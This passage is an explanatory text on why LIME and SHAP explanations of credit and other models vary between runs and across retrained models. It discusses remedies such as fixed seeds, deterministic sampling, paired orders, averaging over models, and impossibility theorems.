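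Hwang and colleagues compared explanations for people with confident predictions (a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%) and people with uncertain ones (40% to 60%). Explanations generally varied more in the uncertain group. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, several models produced less stable rankings for the confident group, again possibly because the attributions were small and close together.

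The reasons given for refusing credit can also change between runs. The FT-Transformer estimated a 94% probability that one applicant in the German Credit data was a bad credit risk. One run gave the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three reasons, while another gave savings, checking account and credit history. The table summarises the five runs.

| Column | Median attribution | Range of attributions | Range of ranks | Runs in which it was in the top three |
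|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

No column was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. But this applicant is an extreme case. For the median person in the same dataset, three columns were in the top three in at least four runs.

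### Background records or coalitions?

Hwang and colleagues warn that their experiment did not control all the randomness inside SHAP. When KernelSHAP sampled coalitions, the seed that should have fixed the sample had no effect. They therefore do not attribute all the variation between runs to the choice of background records.

The caveat matters most for German Credit. Its 16 columns form 65,536 coalitions, and KernelSHAP used at most 1,024 of them. The other three datasets have at most ten columns, so KernelSHAP could use every coalition. The changing background records are therefore the most likely cause of the disagreement on Give Me Some Credit.

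Two further tests support this. For Diabetes, Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training records as background, so neither the records nor the coalitions were chosen at random, and the share of comparisons above the thresholds rounded to zero. For German Credit, they used all 790 training records, but about 9–13% of top-3 lists still differed between runs with the two neural networks. The background was the same in every run, so this disagreement probably came from the sampled coalitions.

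Using more background records reduced the disagreement, but by less than it should reduce sampling error. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of differing top-3 lists for the FT-Transformer from 49% to 19%, about two fifths of its original level. Sixteen times as many records should cut the typical sampling error to about a quarter. Near-ties would explain the difference, since even a small error can reverse them. Hwang and colleagues also summarised the records by K-means clustering, which made runs agree more but often moved the explanations further from those based on all the records.

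Estimating conditional Shapley values did not remove the variation either. In a separate comparison on Diabetes using the FT-Transformer, the leading column differed in 5.2% of comparisons with conditional values and 7.1% with ordinary KernelSHAP. On the experiment's two larger datasets, rerunning the explanation caused more disagreement than retraining the model.

### How a small change becomes a different reason

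A short list turns each column's continuous attribution into a yes-or-no outcome, because the column is either listed or not. In the earlier example of the refused applicant, debts account for 3 of the 11 percentage points, time in the job for 2, and each of the other eighteen columns for a third of a point. If sampling adds a random error to every attribution, typically about 0.1 points, the Euclidean distance between two runs is about 0.6 points, which is small compared with 11.

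Debts and time in the job are a full point apart, so they will practically always come first and second. Third and fourth place go to whichever two of the eighteen equal columns have the largest errors. There are 153 possible pairs, so two runs will give the same four reasons only about once in 153 times. One letter might list a recent move and the number of credit cards as counting against the applicant, while the next might list their age and a previous late payment.

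Reducing the error to a hundredth of a point would make the attributions more precise, but the list would change just as often because the eighteen columns are tied. Even if a program always printed the same two columns, the choice would be arbitrary. If the columns differed slightly, enough sampling would eventually reveal their order, but the difference might still be too small to matter to the applicant.

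Jaccard distance can make a disagreement look more serious than it is. It counts swapping a reason worth 0.34 points for one worth 0.33 as a full replacement, although both runs describe the model in nearly the same way. But a person who receives only the list of reasons cannot know that the two were almost equal, and may spend months reducing their number of credit cards when another run would have led them to do something else.

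## Can the randomness be removed, and at what price?

The simplest remedy is to fix the seed, which makes every run give the same explanation without extra computation. But this doesn't make the explanation more accurate. With ten random orders, about 11% of runs rank the spam email's sentences wrongly, and fixing a seed that produces one of those runs repeats the mistake every time.

The same error can also recur in other applicants' explanations. If the program restarts from the same seed for every applicant, it reuses the same column orders, and any column those orders happen to favour may get too much credit in many applicants' explanations. With fresh draws for each applicant, such errors would at least tend to cancel out across applicants.

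A fixed seed also lets the user choose the answer. With ten orders, B ranks first in about 5.5% of runs, so someone who wants B to be the main reason and tries 50 seeds has a 94% chance of finding one that puts B first. The result would pass a reproducibility check, because anyone who reruns the program with that seed gets the same list. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the seed or trying several others.

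Setting a seed makes an explanation reproducible only if the software uses the seed. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, KernelSHAP's seed had no effect when the program sampled coalitions. Anyone relying on a seed should therefore run the explanation twice with the same seed and compare the results.

### Using real records instead of random copies

Other remedies avoid random draws altogether. *DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) replaces LIME's random copies with training records. It starts with each record as its own cluster, repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until one is left, and cuts this tree of merges where the gap between successive merges is largest. To explain the prediction for a patient, it finds the training record most similar to the patient's and fits a linear surrogate to all the records in that record's cluster.

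Zafar and Khan explained one randomly chosen patient in each of three medical datasets ten times. The average Jaccard distance between LIME's lists was 9–18% when the model was a random forest and 39–58% when it was a neural network. DLIME's distance was always zero because DLIME has no random steps. They did not report fidelity.

This omission matters because the clusters were large. DLIME used two clusters in all three datasets, so it explained every patient in a cluster from the same records, however different the patients were. The hepatitis dataset had only 80 usable patients, a fifth of them reserved for testing, whereas LIME used 5,000 copies. Tan and colleagues object that the resulting surrogate may not describe the model's behaviour near the patient. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, add that there may be few records nearby and that DLIME needs the training data. Someone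 who can only query a bought model may not have that data, so DLIME can be used in fewer cases than LIME.

BELLA, the deterministic method by Radulovic and colleagues, selects a separate set of records for each input. It sorts the records by their distance from that input, fits a linear surrogate to the nearest ones, and repeats this with more and more records. For each set it calculates a confidence interval for how well the surrogate matches the recorded predictions, and it keeps the set whose interval has the highest lower bound. Intervals tend to narrow with more records, so this rule favours large sets. To keep the surrogate short, BELLA drops columns that nearly duplicate others and selects among the rest with the Lasso.

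In one example, a neural network predicted a value of 551 dollars for a telecom customer. BELLA's surrogate used four columns, gave 557 dollars, and also applied to 476 other customers. Across twelve datasets, its surrogates had about half the error of LIME's with the same number of columns. However, the average surrogate covered half of the training records, and on a dataset called Wind it always covered all of them, so every input received almost the same equation. Readers can easily reuse such an explanation but learn little from it about any particular input. The search can also be slow. With 81 columns, BELLA took 242 seconds per explanation and LIME took 22, although BELLA was slightly faster on the median dataset.

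BELLA uses only a table of inputs and their predictions, and never queries the model. It therefore works even when the model is no longer available, but it cannot change one column while keeping the others fixed. If debts and income rise together in the records, BELLA may attribute a prediction to debts when the model uses only income. Radulovic and colleagues acknowledge that the columns in an explanation may not be the ones that produced the prediction. The same objection applies to ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS.

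Both methods are reproducible only while the stored records stay the same. If a bank adds this year's borrowers to the table, it may get a different explanation for last year's refusal.

### Drawing more useful samples

A method can also keep its random draws but waste fewer queries. When LIME explains photographs with a narrow kernel, it gives almost all its copies a negligible weight. GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, builds the weights into the sampling instead. It draws nearby copies often and distant ones rarely, then counts them all equally. With unlimited copies, it gives the same explanation as LIME.

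GLIME needed only 200 to 400 copies for stable explanations, but part of this result is less impressive than it looks. In the version of GLIME that switches regions on and off, the probability that a given region is missing from a copy is

$$\frac{e^{-1/\sigma^2}}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

At the default width of 0.25, GLIME has about a one in nine million chance of removing any given region from a copy. If a photograph has 20 regions, 400 copies would almost certainly all be the intact photograph. Repeated runs would agree perfectly but contain no information about which regions matter. At a width of 0.5, about three copies in ten lack at least one region. That makes the comparison with LIME more meaningful, and GLIME still needed fewer copies.

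Another version adds slight random noise to the input instead of removing regions, and it was also stable at the default width. But its attributions, like SmoothGrad's, describe how the prediction responds to slight changes in the input rather than to the removal of a region.

A simpler improvement to SHAP is to pair each random order with its reverse. For the spam email, one pair gives the following.

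| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.2** | **0.1** |

The averages are the exact Shapley values, and any other order paired with its reverse would give them too. To see why, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is not. The filter's eight outputs then follow the formula

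$$v = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1c + 0.4ab.$$

Only the last term depends on the order. Whichever of sentences A and B is added later gets the whole 0.4. Reversing the order gives the 0.4 to the other sentence, so averaging over the two orders splits it equally, as the Shapley value does.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that one order and its reverse are enough whenever units interact only in pairs. For a form with twenty columns, this requires evaluating 40 coalitions instead of 1,048,576. The shortcut depends on knowing that there are no larger interactions, which the auditor usually cannot know in advance.

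Suppose the filter also added 0.3 when all three sentences were present. The last sentence added would get all of it, so averaging the orders A, B, C and C, B, A would give A and C 0.15 each and B nothing. The Shapley value would give each sentence 0.1. Another pair of orders could give nothing to A or C instead, so runs would disagree again. In a test by Mayer and Wüthrich with such an interaction, a single pair of orders gave one unit 1.48 instead of 0.60. If two pairs of orders give different answers, the model must have an interaction among three or more units, and the auditor needs a larger sample.

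KernelSHAP can use the same idea by pairing each coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other units. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that, with enough coalitions, pairing gives exactly the same attributions as a surrogate with an extra term for every pair of units. Pairing therefore accounts for all pairwise effects without fitting them, which explains why it also helps with models that have larger interactions.

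Pairing does not help every estimator on every model. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) studies estimators that take weighted averages of the coalitions' values instead of fitting a regression. It proves that pairing reduces their average squared error if the product of a coalition's value and its complement's value is positive on average. This condition always holds for a model that outputs positive probabilities, but it can fail for outputs such as log-odds, which may be positive or negative.

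### Fitting the interactions

Fumagalli and colleagues' PolySHAP adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's surrogate. Each unit's attribution is its own coefficient plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In the spam filter's formula, A has a coefficient of 0.2 and splits the 0.4 interaction with B, so its attribution is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. The reader still sees one number per sentence, so the explanation is as easy to read as before.

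The extra terms require more queries. A form with 20 columns has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a surrogate that includes them all, along with the 20 single columns, needs at least 1,350 coalitions. A form with 100 columns has 161,700 triples. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that PolySHAP returns the exact Shapley values once it has used every coalition, whichever interactions the user includes. In their tests on 15 explanation problems with 8 to 101 units, PolySHAP improved on paired KernelSHAP only when it included triples, because paired sampling already accounts for pairs. It was the most accurate method on several of the smaller tables, but the gains were modest with 60 or more units because it could include only a few triples.

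Another improvement is to sample coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly each coalition's output can pull the fitted surrogate towards it. In 2025, Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter showed that, for KernelSHAP, this means choosing every coalition size equally often. With twenty columns, about 5.3% of the sampled coalitions then contain ten columns, compared with 2.8% under KernelSHAP's usual rule. The program corrects for the difference by changing the regression weights.

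This rule comes with a guarantee, which Fumagalli and colleagues restate for surrogates with interactions. Let $d'$ be the number of coefficients. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the surrogate's weighted squared error is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible error if the number of sampled coalitions is of the order of

$$d' \log\frac{d'}{\delta} + \frac{d'}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

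The guarantee is about the surrogate's fit, but it can also ensure a correct ranking. For the spam email, the best linear surrogate has a total squared error of 0.16. The smallest error is 0.20 for surrogates that tie A with B, and 0.17 for those that tie B with C. So any surrogate whose error is within 6% of the minimum ranks all three sentences correctly. If B and C were half as far apart, this margin would shrink to about 1.5%, and the second term of the formula would be four times as large.

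Li and colleagues bound the error in the attributions directly. The number of coalitions their method needs for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of units. With twenty columns and outputs between 0 and 1, their formula requires about 730,000 coalitions to keep the Euclidean error below 0.05 with 95% probability. The comparable bound for LIME on tables is 7 × 10²² copies. The 730,000 is not far below the 1,048,576 coalitions that would give the exact answer, but with a hundred columns the formula requires only about 4.8 million coalitions out of 10³⁰.

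The best way to sample also depends on the model. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), many estimators that look different share the same main source of error, which depends on how they draw coalitions and on what their surrogate, explicit or implied, fails to capture. The paper's method uses some queries for a trial sample, fits a surrogate, and then draws more of the coalitions where the surrogate is likely to be wrong. For the same number of queries, it had a lower average squared error than existing estimators.

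### Sampling until the list settles

The number of samples can also depend on how closely the candidate columns are matched, as in S-LIME, the method by Zhou and colleagues. LIME's Lasso adds columns one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. Before accepting a column, S-LIME tests whether it would still rank above the runner-up in a fresh sample. If the lead is too small to be sure, S-LIME calculates how many perturbed copies it needs, draws them and starts again.

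Suppose 1,000 copies give a test statistic of 0.8, and the test requires 1.645. The statistic grows with the square root of the number of copies, so S-LIME needs

$$1{,}000 \times \left(\frac{1.645}{0.8}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}200$$

copies. If two columns are exactly tied, no number is large enough, so the user has to set a limit.

Zhou and colleagues explained the same breast cancer prediction 20 times. LIME's top-5 lists, made with 1,000 copies, had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.59, while S-LIME's, made with up to 10,000, had 0.85. S-LIME's first four columns were always the same, but two others had almost equal effects and alternated in fifth place. On a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 hourly measurements, S-LIME, with a limit of 100,000 copies, raised the similarity from 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another. The comparison somewhat overstates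 S-LIME's advantage, because LIME's library uses 5,000 copies for tables by default.

S-LIME is as readable as LIME and still needs only to query the model, so the added stability mainly requires more computing time. But it fits the same kind of surrogate as LIME. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few columns may describe the sepsis network poorly, and a larger sample would only make that poor description more repeatable.

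### Adding prior knowledge

When queries are slow, drawing 100,000 copies is not an option. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, give the example of an image classifier for which LIME can process only about 100 copies in 20 seconds. Their method combines what the copies show with a prior, an estimate of each attribution made beforehand. In the simplest case, with a single column and equally weighted copies, the result is

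$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\hat\beta.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ copies, $\lambda$ measures confidence in the prior, $\alpha$ is the precision of the new data, and $w$ is each copy's weight.

Suppose earlier explanations suggest that debts usually contribute 6 points, and the bank gives this figure the weight of 300 copies. It then draws 100 new copies, with $\alpha w = 1$. If one run estimates 9 points and another 5, combining each with the earlier figure gives 6.75 and 5.75, so the gap between the runs shrinks from 4 points to 1. But if debts really contribute 9 points for this applicant, both results are too low, and further runs will tend to repeat the error.

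Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". With no new copies, the result would be the prior itself. It would be perfectly reproducible but would use no information from queries about this prediction.

Each source of the prior has a drawback. Zhao and colleagues took some priors from explanations of similar inputs, but had no rigorous rule for deciding which inputs were similar. For images, they used Grad-CAM, which improved fidelity but requires access to the network's internals, so the combined method was no longer model-agnostic. They also tried a tool that searches for backdoors, hidden patterns that make a network misclassify an image. In one test, this prior missed the true pattern entirely, yet BayLIME's overlap with the pattern was 0.41, compared with 0.39 for LIME, so an imperfect prior can still help slightly. Without an informative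 prior, BayLIME's results varied as much as LIME's.

### When runs agree on a different answer

Agreement between runs is not enough to judge a remedy, as a common shortcut in SHAP shows most clearly. Averaging over thousands of background records is slow, so users often summarise them with K-means, which groups similar records and represents each group by its average. Hwang and colleagues found that this made runs agree more often. But when they compared the resulting explanations with those based on all the background records, between 78% and 90% of the comparisons on one dataset exceeded the threshold they had set using simulated random explanations.

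This is because the summary changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for debts up to 20,000 euros and 40% for anything higher. Half of the background records have debts of 10,000 euros and the other half 30,000, so the average prediction is 25%. If K-means merges them all into one record with debts of 20,000 euros, the prediction for that record is 10%. For an applicant who owes 30,000 euros, the attribution for debts is 15 points with the real records and 30 points with the summary. Running KernelSHAP with more coalitions would not remove this difference, because each attribution is already exact for its own background data.

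A linear model would not have this problem, since its prediction for an average record equals the average of its predictions for the individual records. For other models, the error depends on how much the predictions vary within each group. Using more groups should reduce the error but saves less computation. Using all the records removes the random choice without changing the intended comparison, but replacing 100 records with 36,000 takes 360 times as many queries.

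A user could deliberately compare applicants with a few typical people, and a summary might suit that purpose. The explanation should then include a note about this choice, because a reader will otherwise assume that it compares the applicant with the full set of records.

### Reporting a range

A bank could show the variation by running the explanation several times and reporting a range for each attribution. Five runs take five times as many queries as one, but averaging them reduces the typical sampling error to about 45% of a single run's. Reporting a range would also make it harder for the bank to pick a convenient seed, provided it has to include every run.

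If the runs are independent, the probability that a sixth run falls outside the range of the first five is one in three for any given column. The bank would need 19 runs to reduce that probability to one in ten for the next run. It would take less computation to estimate the spread from the coalitions in a single run, using a formula that Mayer and Wüthrich derived for KernelSHAP. In an example with four units, the theoretical spread closely matched that of 1,000 repeated runs, even when each run used only 256 coalitions. But the formula treats the background records as fixed, so a bank that selects 100 records at random still needs to repeat the calculation with other selections.

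Ranges show how much an explanation varies between runs, but they make it longer. For the German Credit applicant whose reasons changed between runs, savings contributed between 3 and 7 percentage points, and credit amount between 2 and 9. A developer can use these figures, but an applicant has to read two numbers per reason and may still not learn which reason matters most. People in the apartment-price experiments predicted a model's output less accurately when they saw eight weights than when they saw two, so adding a second number to each weight could make their predictions even less accurate.

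The bank could instead use the repeated runs to shorten the list, naming only reasons that make the top three in, say, at least four of five runs. This would leave three reasons for the median person in the German Credit data, but none for the applicant whose reasons kept changing, who would then not get the explanation they are entitled to.

Grouping near-ties avoids an empty list. In the earlier example with eighteen tied columns, the letter could name debts and time in the job, and add that the other 6 of the 11 points are spread about evenly over the rest of the form. Small sampling errors would not change this statement. It gives the applicant two specific reasons instead of four, but the other two would have been arbitrary.

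## Can an explanation be faithful, complete and stable under retraining?

If a bank removes all sampling error from its explanations, for example by using TreeSHAP on a tree model, every run on the same model gives the same explanation. But the explanation can still change when the bank retrains the model, because different models can fit the same records equally well.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models can be similarly accurate on the same data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as a group of models trained on the same data that perform about equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the inputs that matter can differ between such models even when their predictions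 are identical.

Income and debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments, are a typical pair of correlated columns. Suppose a small credit model uses only these two. Let $a$ measure how far an applicant's income is below average and $b$ how far the ratio is above average, scaled so that the refused applicant scores 1 on both. Two training runs produce these models, in percentage points of risk:

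$$f_1 = 20 + 8a + 3b, \qquad f_2 = 20 + 3a + 8b.$$

For most borrowers $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, so the models nearly agree and past records provide little basis for choosing between them. Both give the refused applicant 31%. But the exact attributions are 8 points for income and 3 for the ratio in the first model, and 3 for income and 8 for the ratio in the second. The models differ noticeably only for unusual people, such as someone with the applicant's income and an average ratio, who gets 28% from the first model and 23% from the second.

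Boosted tree models such as XGBoost are prone to this because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If an early tree happens to split on income, it accounts for much of what the ratio could have explained, so later trees gain less from splitting on the ratio. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) gives evidence that this concentrates SHAP attributions on an arbitrary feature in a correlated group.

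### The conflict between the three properties

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem about rankings of columns. In the theorem, a ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one column above another whenever the first has a larger attribution in that model. A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it ranks every pair of columns without ties.

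Suppose two good models rank income and the ratio in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is not faithful to the model that gives the ratio the larger attribution. Putting the ratio first would make the ranking unfaithful to the other model. The bank must therefore let the ranking change when it retrains, accept a ranking that is wrong for one of the models, or leave the two features tied.

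The attributions in the paper measure a column's importance across many people, usually as the average size of its SHAP values. The proof doesn't depend on that, so it also covers the reasons given to one applicant, but it requires two models. If the bank keeps the same model, TreeSHAP can give a faithful and complete ranking that is the same on every run.

Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. The theorem is therefore certain but adds rather little, and they concede in an appendix that a fixed ranking obviously cannot agree with models that disagree with each other.

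Their more detailed results need further assumptions. For boosted trees, they derive that the column used first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the attribution of its partner, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. This assumes that a column's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that this number follows a particular formula. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3. In their simulations, the ratio of split counts was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The results on how averages over many models converge need the most assumptions. Lean confirms that such conclusions follow from the assumptions, but cannot confirm that real models satisfy them.

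The theorem also concerns only the order of the columns, so a reversal can be large or tiny. The 8 and 3 points above are interventional values. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, and people who score 1 on one column average 0.9 on the other. The first model's conditional values are then 5.75 for income and 5.25 for the ratio. The second model reverses them, but the gap is now half a point instead of 5 points. Someone who sees only the ranked lists would find two different main reasons, even though the two columns are nearly tied in both models. Caraker and colleagues prove that the conditional order can flip whenever two columns have equal causal effects and symmetric causal roles. They tested this with the SHAP library's interventional mode, which they acknowledge is not a definitive test.

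### How often retraining changes the order

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how often good models rank features differently. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset and explained them with TreeSHAP. Two measurements of tumour cells with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%.

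Across the whole dataset, 37% of pairs of columns were unstable, meaning that their order flipped more than 10% of the time. Some of this instability came from testing each model on different patients. When every model was tested on the same patients, the share fell to 23%.

They also measured the effects of retraining and sampling error separately. When they explained one neural network 20 times with different background records, 11% of pairs were unstable, compared with 87% when they trained 20 networks. This dataset has only 569 patients, and the relative size of the two effects can differ in other datasets. On the smaller datasets in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, but on the larger ones it did not.

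The evidence on credit is mixed. In their introduction, Caraker and colleagues warn that income and debt-to-income ratio can each come first about half the time. Yet in their simulated credit data, the two had a correlation of 0.99 and swapped places only 8% of the time. Income and credit score never swapped, despite a correlation of 0.98. On 32,581 real loans from the American lender Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable.

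Explanations were less stable in a simulation designed around five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation. Correlated columns therefore make explanations unstable mainly when they are also about equally important.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in the less common order in at least three of the 20 models. By this test, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 columns and 93% for those with 20 or more.

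This criterion is easy to meet because a single pair is enough, even one near the bottom of the ranking that no reader would see. Datasets with more columns also have more pairs, and so more chances to meet it. Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound because testing 20 models often misses a pair that flips 10% of the time. But testing 20 models can also produce false positives. By their own calculation, a pair that flips only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs that varied independently, at least one would be counted as unstable about 90% of the time. The survey shows that reversals are common somewhere in the ranking, but not that 68% of datasets produce unreliable main reasons.

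### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which gives up completeness. The bank trains 25 or more models on its data, calculates SHAP values for each and averages them. It reports a tie between columns that the average cannot separate.

An average alone almost never produces an exact tie, so the bank needs a rule for declaring one. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap between two columns by its estimated error, and treat the columns as tied if the result is below 1.96. Suppose that across 25 models, income leads the ratio by 0.4 points on average, and the gap typically varies by 2 points from model to model. The result is

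$$\frac{0.4}{2/\sqrt{25}} = 1,$$

so the two are tied. With 100 models and the same figures, the result would be 2, and income would rank first. A tie can therefore mean either that two columns are equally important or that the bank trained too few models to separate them.

In a test on simulated data, the order of correlated columns flipped 16–19% of the time with single models and 3–4% of the time with averages over 25 models. Repeating the explanation of a single model on resampled data made no difference, as expected, because the disagreement does not come from sampling inside the explanation.

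Averaging worked less well on the breast cancer pair that behaved like a coin toss. Averages over 25 models still flipped 30% of the time. The reported rate for 50 models is zero, but there were only 50 models, so every average of 50 was probably the same one. The paper's formula requires about 120 models to bring this pair's rate down to 5%. The simulation with refused applicants has a similar weakness. The paper reports that averaging made every applicant's main reason stable, but 25 models provide only one average of 25, so there was no second average to compare it with.

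Averaging also requires more access than LIME or KernelSHAP do. The bank needs the training data and the training procedure, and must pay for 25 training runs. If the bank bought its model and can only query it, this remedy is unavailable.

### Does the average explain the decision?

One model refused the applicant, but an average over 25 models describes what such models tend to do. For the two small credit models, the average attribution is 5.5 points for each column. Suppose the bank used the first model and lends when the predicted risk is below 25%. If the applicant's income rose to the average while the ratio stayed the same, the risk would fall to 23% and the bank would lend. If only the ratio improved to the average, the risk would be 28% and the bank would refuse again. The equal averages don't show this difference, and subtracting 5.5 points from the original 31% risk gives 25.5%,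 which wrongly suggests that neither change would be enough.

The problem can be worse if the bank's model ignores one of the columns. A linear model fitted with the Lasso often keeps one of two nearly identical columns and drops the other. If the bank's model dropped the debt-to-income ratio, an explanation averaged over retrained models could still list it as one of the reasons for a refusal in which it played no part. That would be hard to reconcile with a legal duty to explain the principles actually applied.

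Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models learns, and say that DASH serves the second purpose. For debugging a deployed model, they advise reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability. For refusal letters, they recommend using the average and naming income and the ratio jointly as the main risk factors. But the deployed model's own attributions are better for explaining a single refusal, because the applicant is asking about that decision.

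The bank could close the gap by basing its decisions on the average of the 25 models' predictions. Shapley values add up across models, so with the same background records, the average of the models' attributions exactly equals the attribution for their average prediction. The bank would then need to run all 25 models for each applicant and average that applicant's signed attributions. DASH instead averages their absolute values, which do not add up in this way.

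A less demanding option is to treat income and the ratio as one unit. Both small models give that unit 11 points for the refused applicant, so the explanation is faithful to either model and survives retraining. But it doesn't tell the applicant which of the two to improve, the detail on which the models disagree. Grouping also helps only where the models give similar predictions. For the person with an average ratio, the unit would get 8 points from one model and 3 from the other.

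### When exact attributions cannot answer the question

Even for a single fixed model, people may not be able to learn what they want to know from an exact attribution. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for complete and linear methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

"Complete" here means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus a reference output, as SHAP's do, and has nothing to do with ties. "Linear" means, roughly, that the attributions for a sum of models are the sum of the attributions for each model, as Shapley's conditions require. By the theorem, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about how a model behaves, for moderately rich classes of models.

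To see why, suppose a model uses only debts. Half the background records have debts of 10,000 euros, half have debts of 20,000, and the applicant owes 30,000.

| Debts in euros | 10,000 | 20,000 | 28,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model A | 15% | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| Risk in model B | 15% | 25% | 35% | 31% |

The average background prediction is 20% in both models, so both give debts an attribution of 11 points. The applicant wants to know whether repaying 2,000 euros would lower the risk. It would in model A, but in model B it would raise the risk by four points. Anyone who sees only the 11 points must give the same answer for both models, so the answer will be wrong for one of them. Adding background records would not remove the problem, because model B could offset its higher predictions near 28,000 euros with lower ones elsewhere.

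A class is rich enough for the theorem if it contains models that can bend like model B, which is easily true of neural networks but not of linear models. In a linear model, the attribution divided by the distance from the average gives the column's weight, which answers the question exactly. The theorem is about what can happen within a class, so it doesn't imply that SHAP misleads people about every neural network. It also doesn't rule out reproducibility, since the 11 points are exact and would be the same on every run. Caraker and colleagues' theorem similarly allows a repeatable ranking for a fixed model.

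Knowing more about the model can help. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that SHAP values become informative, in a formal sense, if they come with a guarantee that they hardly change for similar inputs. Because the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, this guarantee also limits how much the prediction can change. If each of twenty attributions changes by at most 0.1 points, for instance, the prediction changes by at most 2 points, which rules out model B's four-point rise. But the guarantee doesn't cover retraining, models rarely come with one, and someone who can only query a model would struggle to establish it.

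Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and then querying the model directly. For the applicant, this takes one extra query with debts set to 28,000 euros. The answer is exact, reproducible and easy to read, and getting it requires no access to the model's internals. Changing only race to see whether a score changes is the same kind of query.

Direct queries work best for narrow questions. Trying every combination of ten values in three columns takes a manageable 1,000 queries, but doing the same for all twenty columns would take 10²⁰. Someone looking for the combination of changes that would reverse a refusal must therefore limit the search to changes the applicant could realistically make, or go back to sampling.

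## What changes when the input has thousands of parts?

A loan form with twenty columns is a small input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, and a long document has tens of thousands of words. Some tables also have many columns. Molnar and colleagues mention a study that looked for links between people's personalities and 1,821 measurements of their phone use.

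Having thousands of parts in the input makes any kind of model harder to explain, even a linear one. If a linear model has 10,000 input columns, an auditor who can only query it generally needs 10,001 queries to work out its weights and intercept, and no reader could take in a list that long.

### What grows with the number of units

Each additional unit doubles the number of coalitions, so an input with 1,000 units has roughly 10³⁰¹ of them. The SHAP library would by default evaluate about 4,000. Such a small share can be enough, since an opinion poll of 2,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. But a poll estimates only a few numbers, while SHAP has to estimate a thousand from one sample. The sample may also contain no example of a rare combination that the model depends on.

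The number of queries needed for a given precision therefore grows too, at very different rates under the known guarantees. In Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem for LIME, doubling the number of image regions multiplies the required copies by 2⁷ = 128. For the version of KernelSHAP in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), doubling the number of units only slightly more than doubles the required coalitions. Both guarantees are upper limits on the queries needed. Fitting interactions takes more queries under either method, because a thousand units form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

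In a long list, columns are also more likely to rank near the top by chance. Suppose sampling typically adds an error of 0.1 points to each attribution. Among 20 columns that have no effect, the largest estimate will be about 0.19 points on average, and among 1,000 such columns about 0.32. A column that really contributes 0.3 points would usually stand out on the 20-column form, but on the 1,000-column form it would more often than not rank below a column that contributes nothing.

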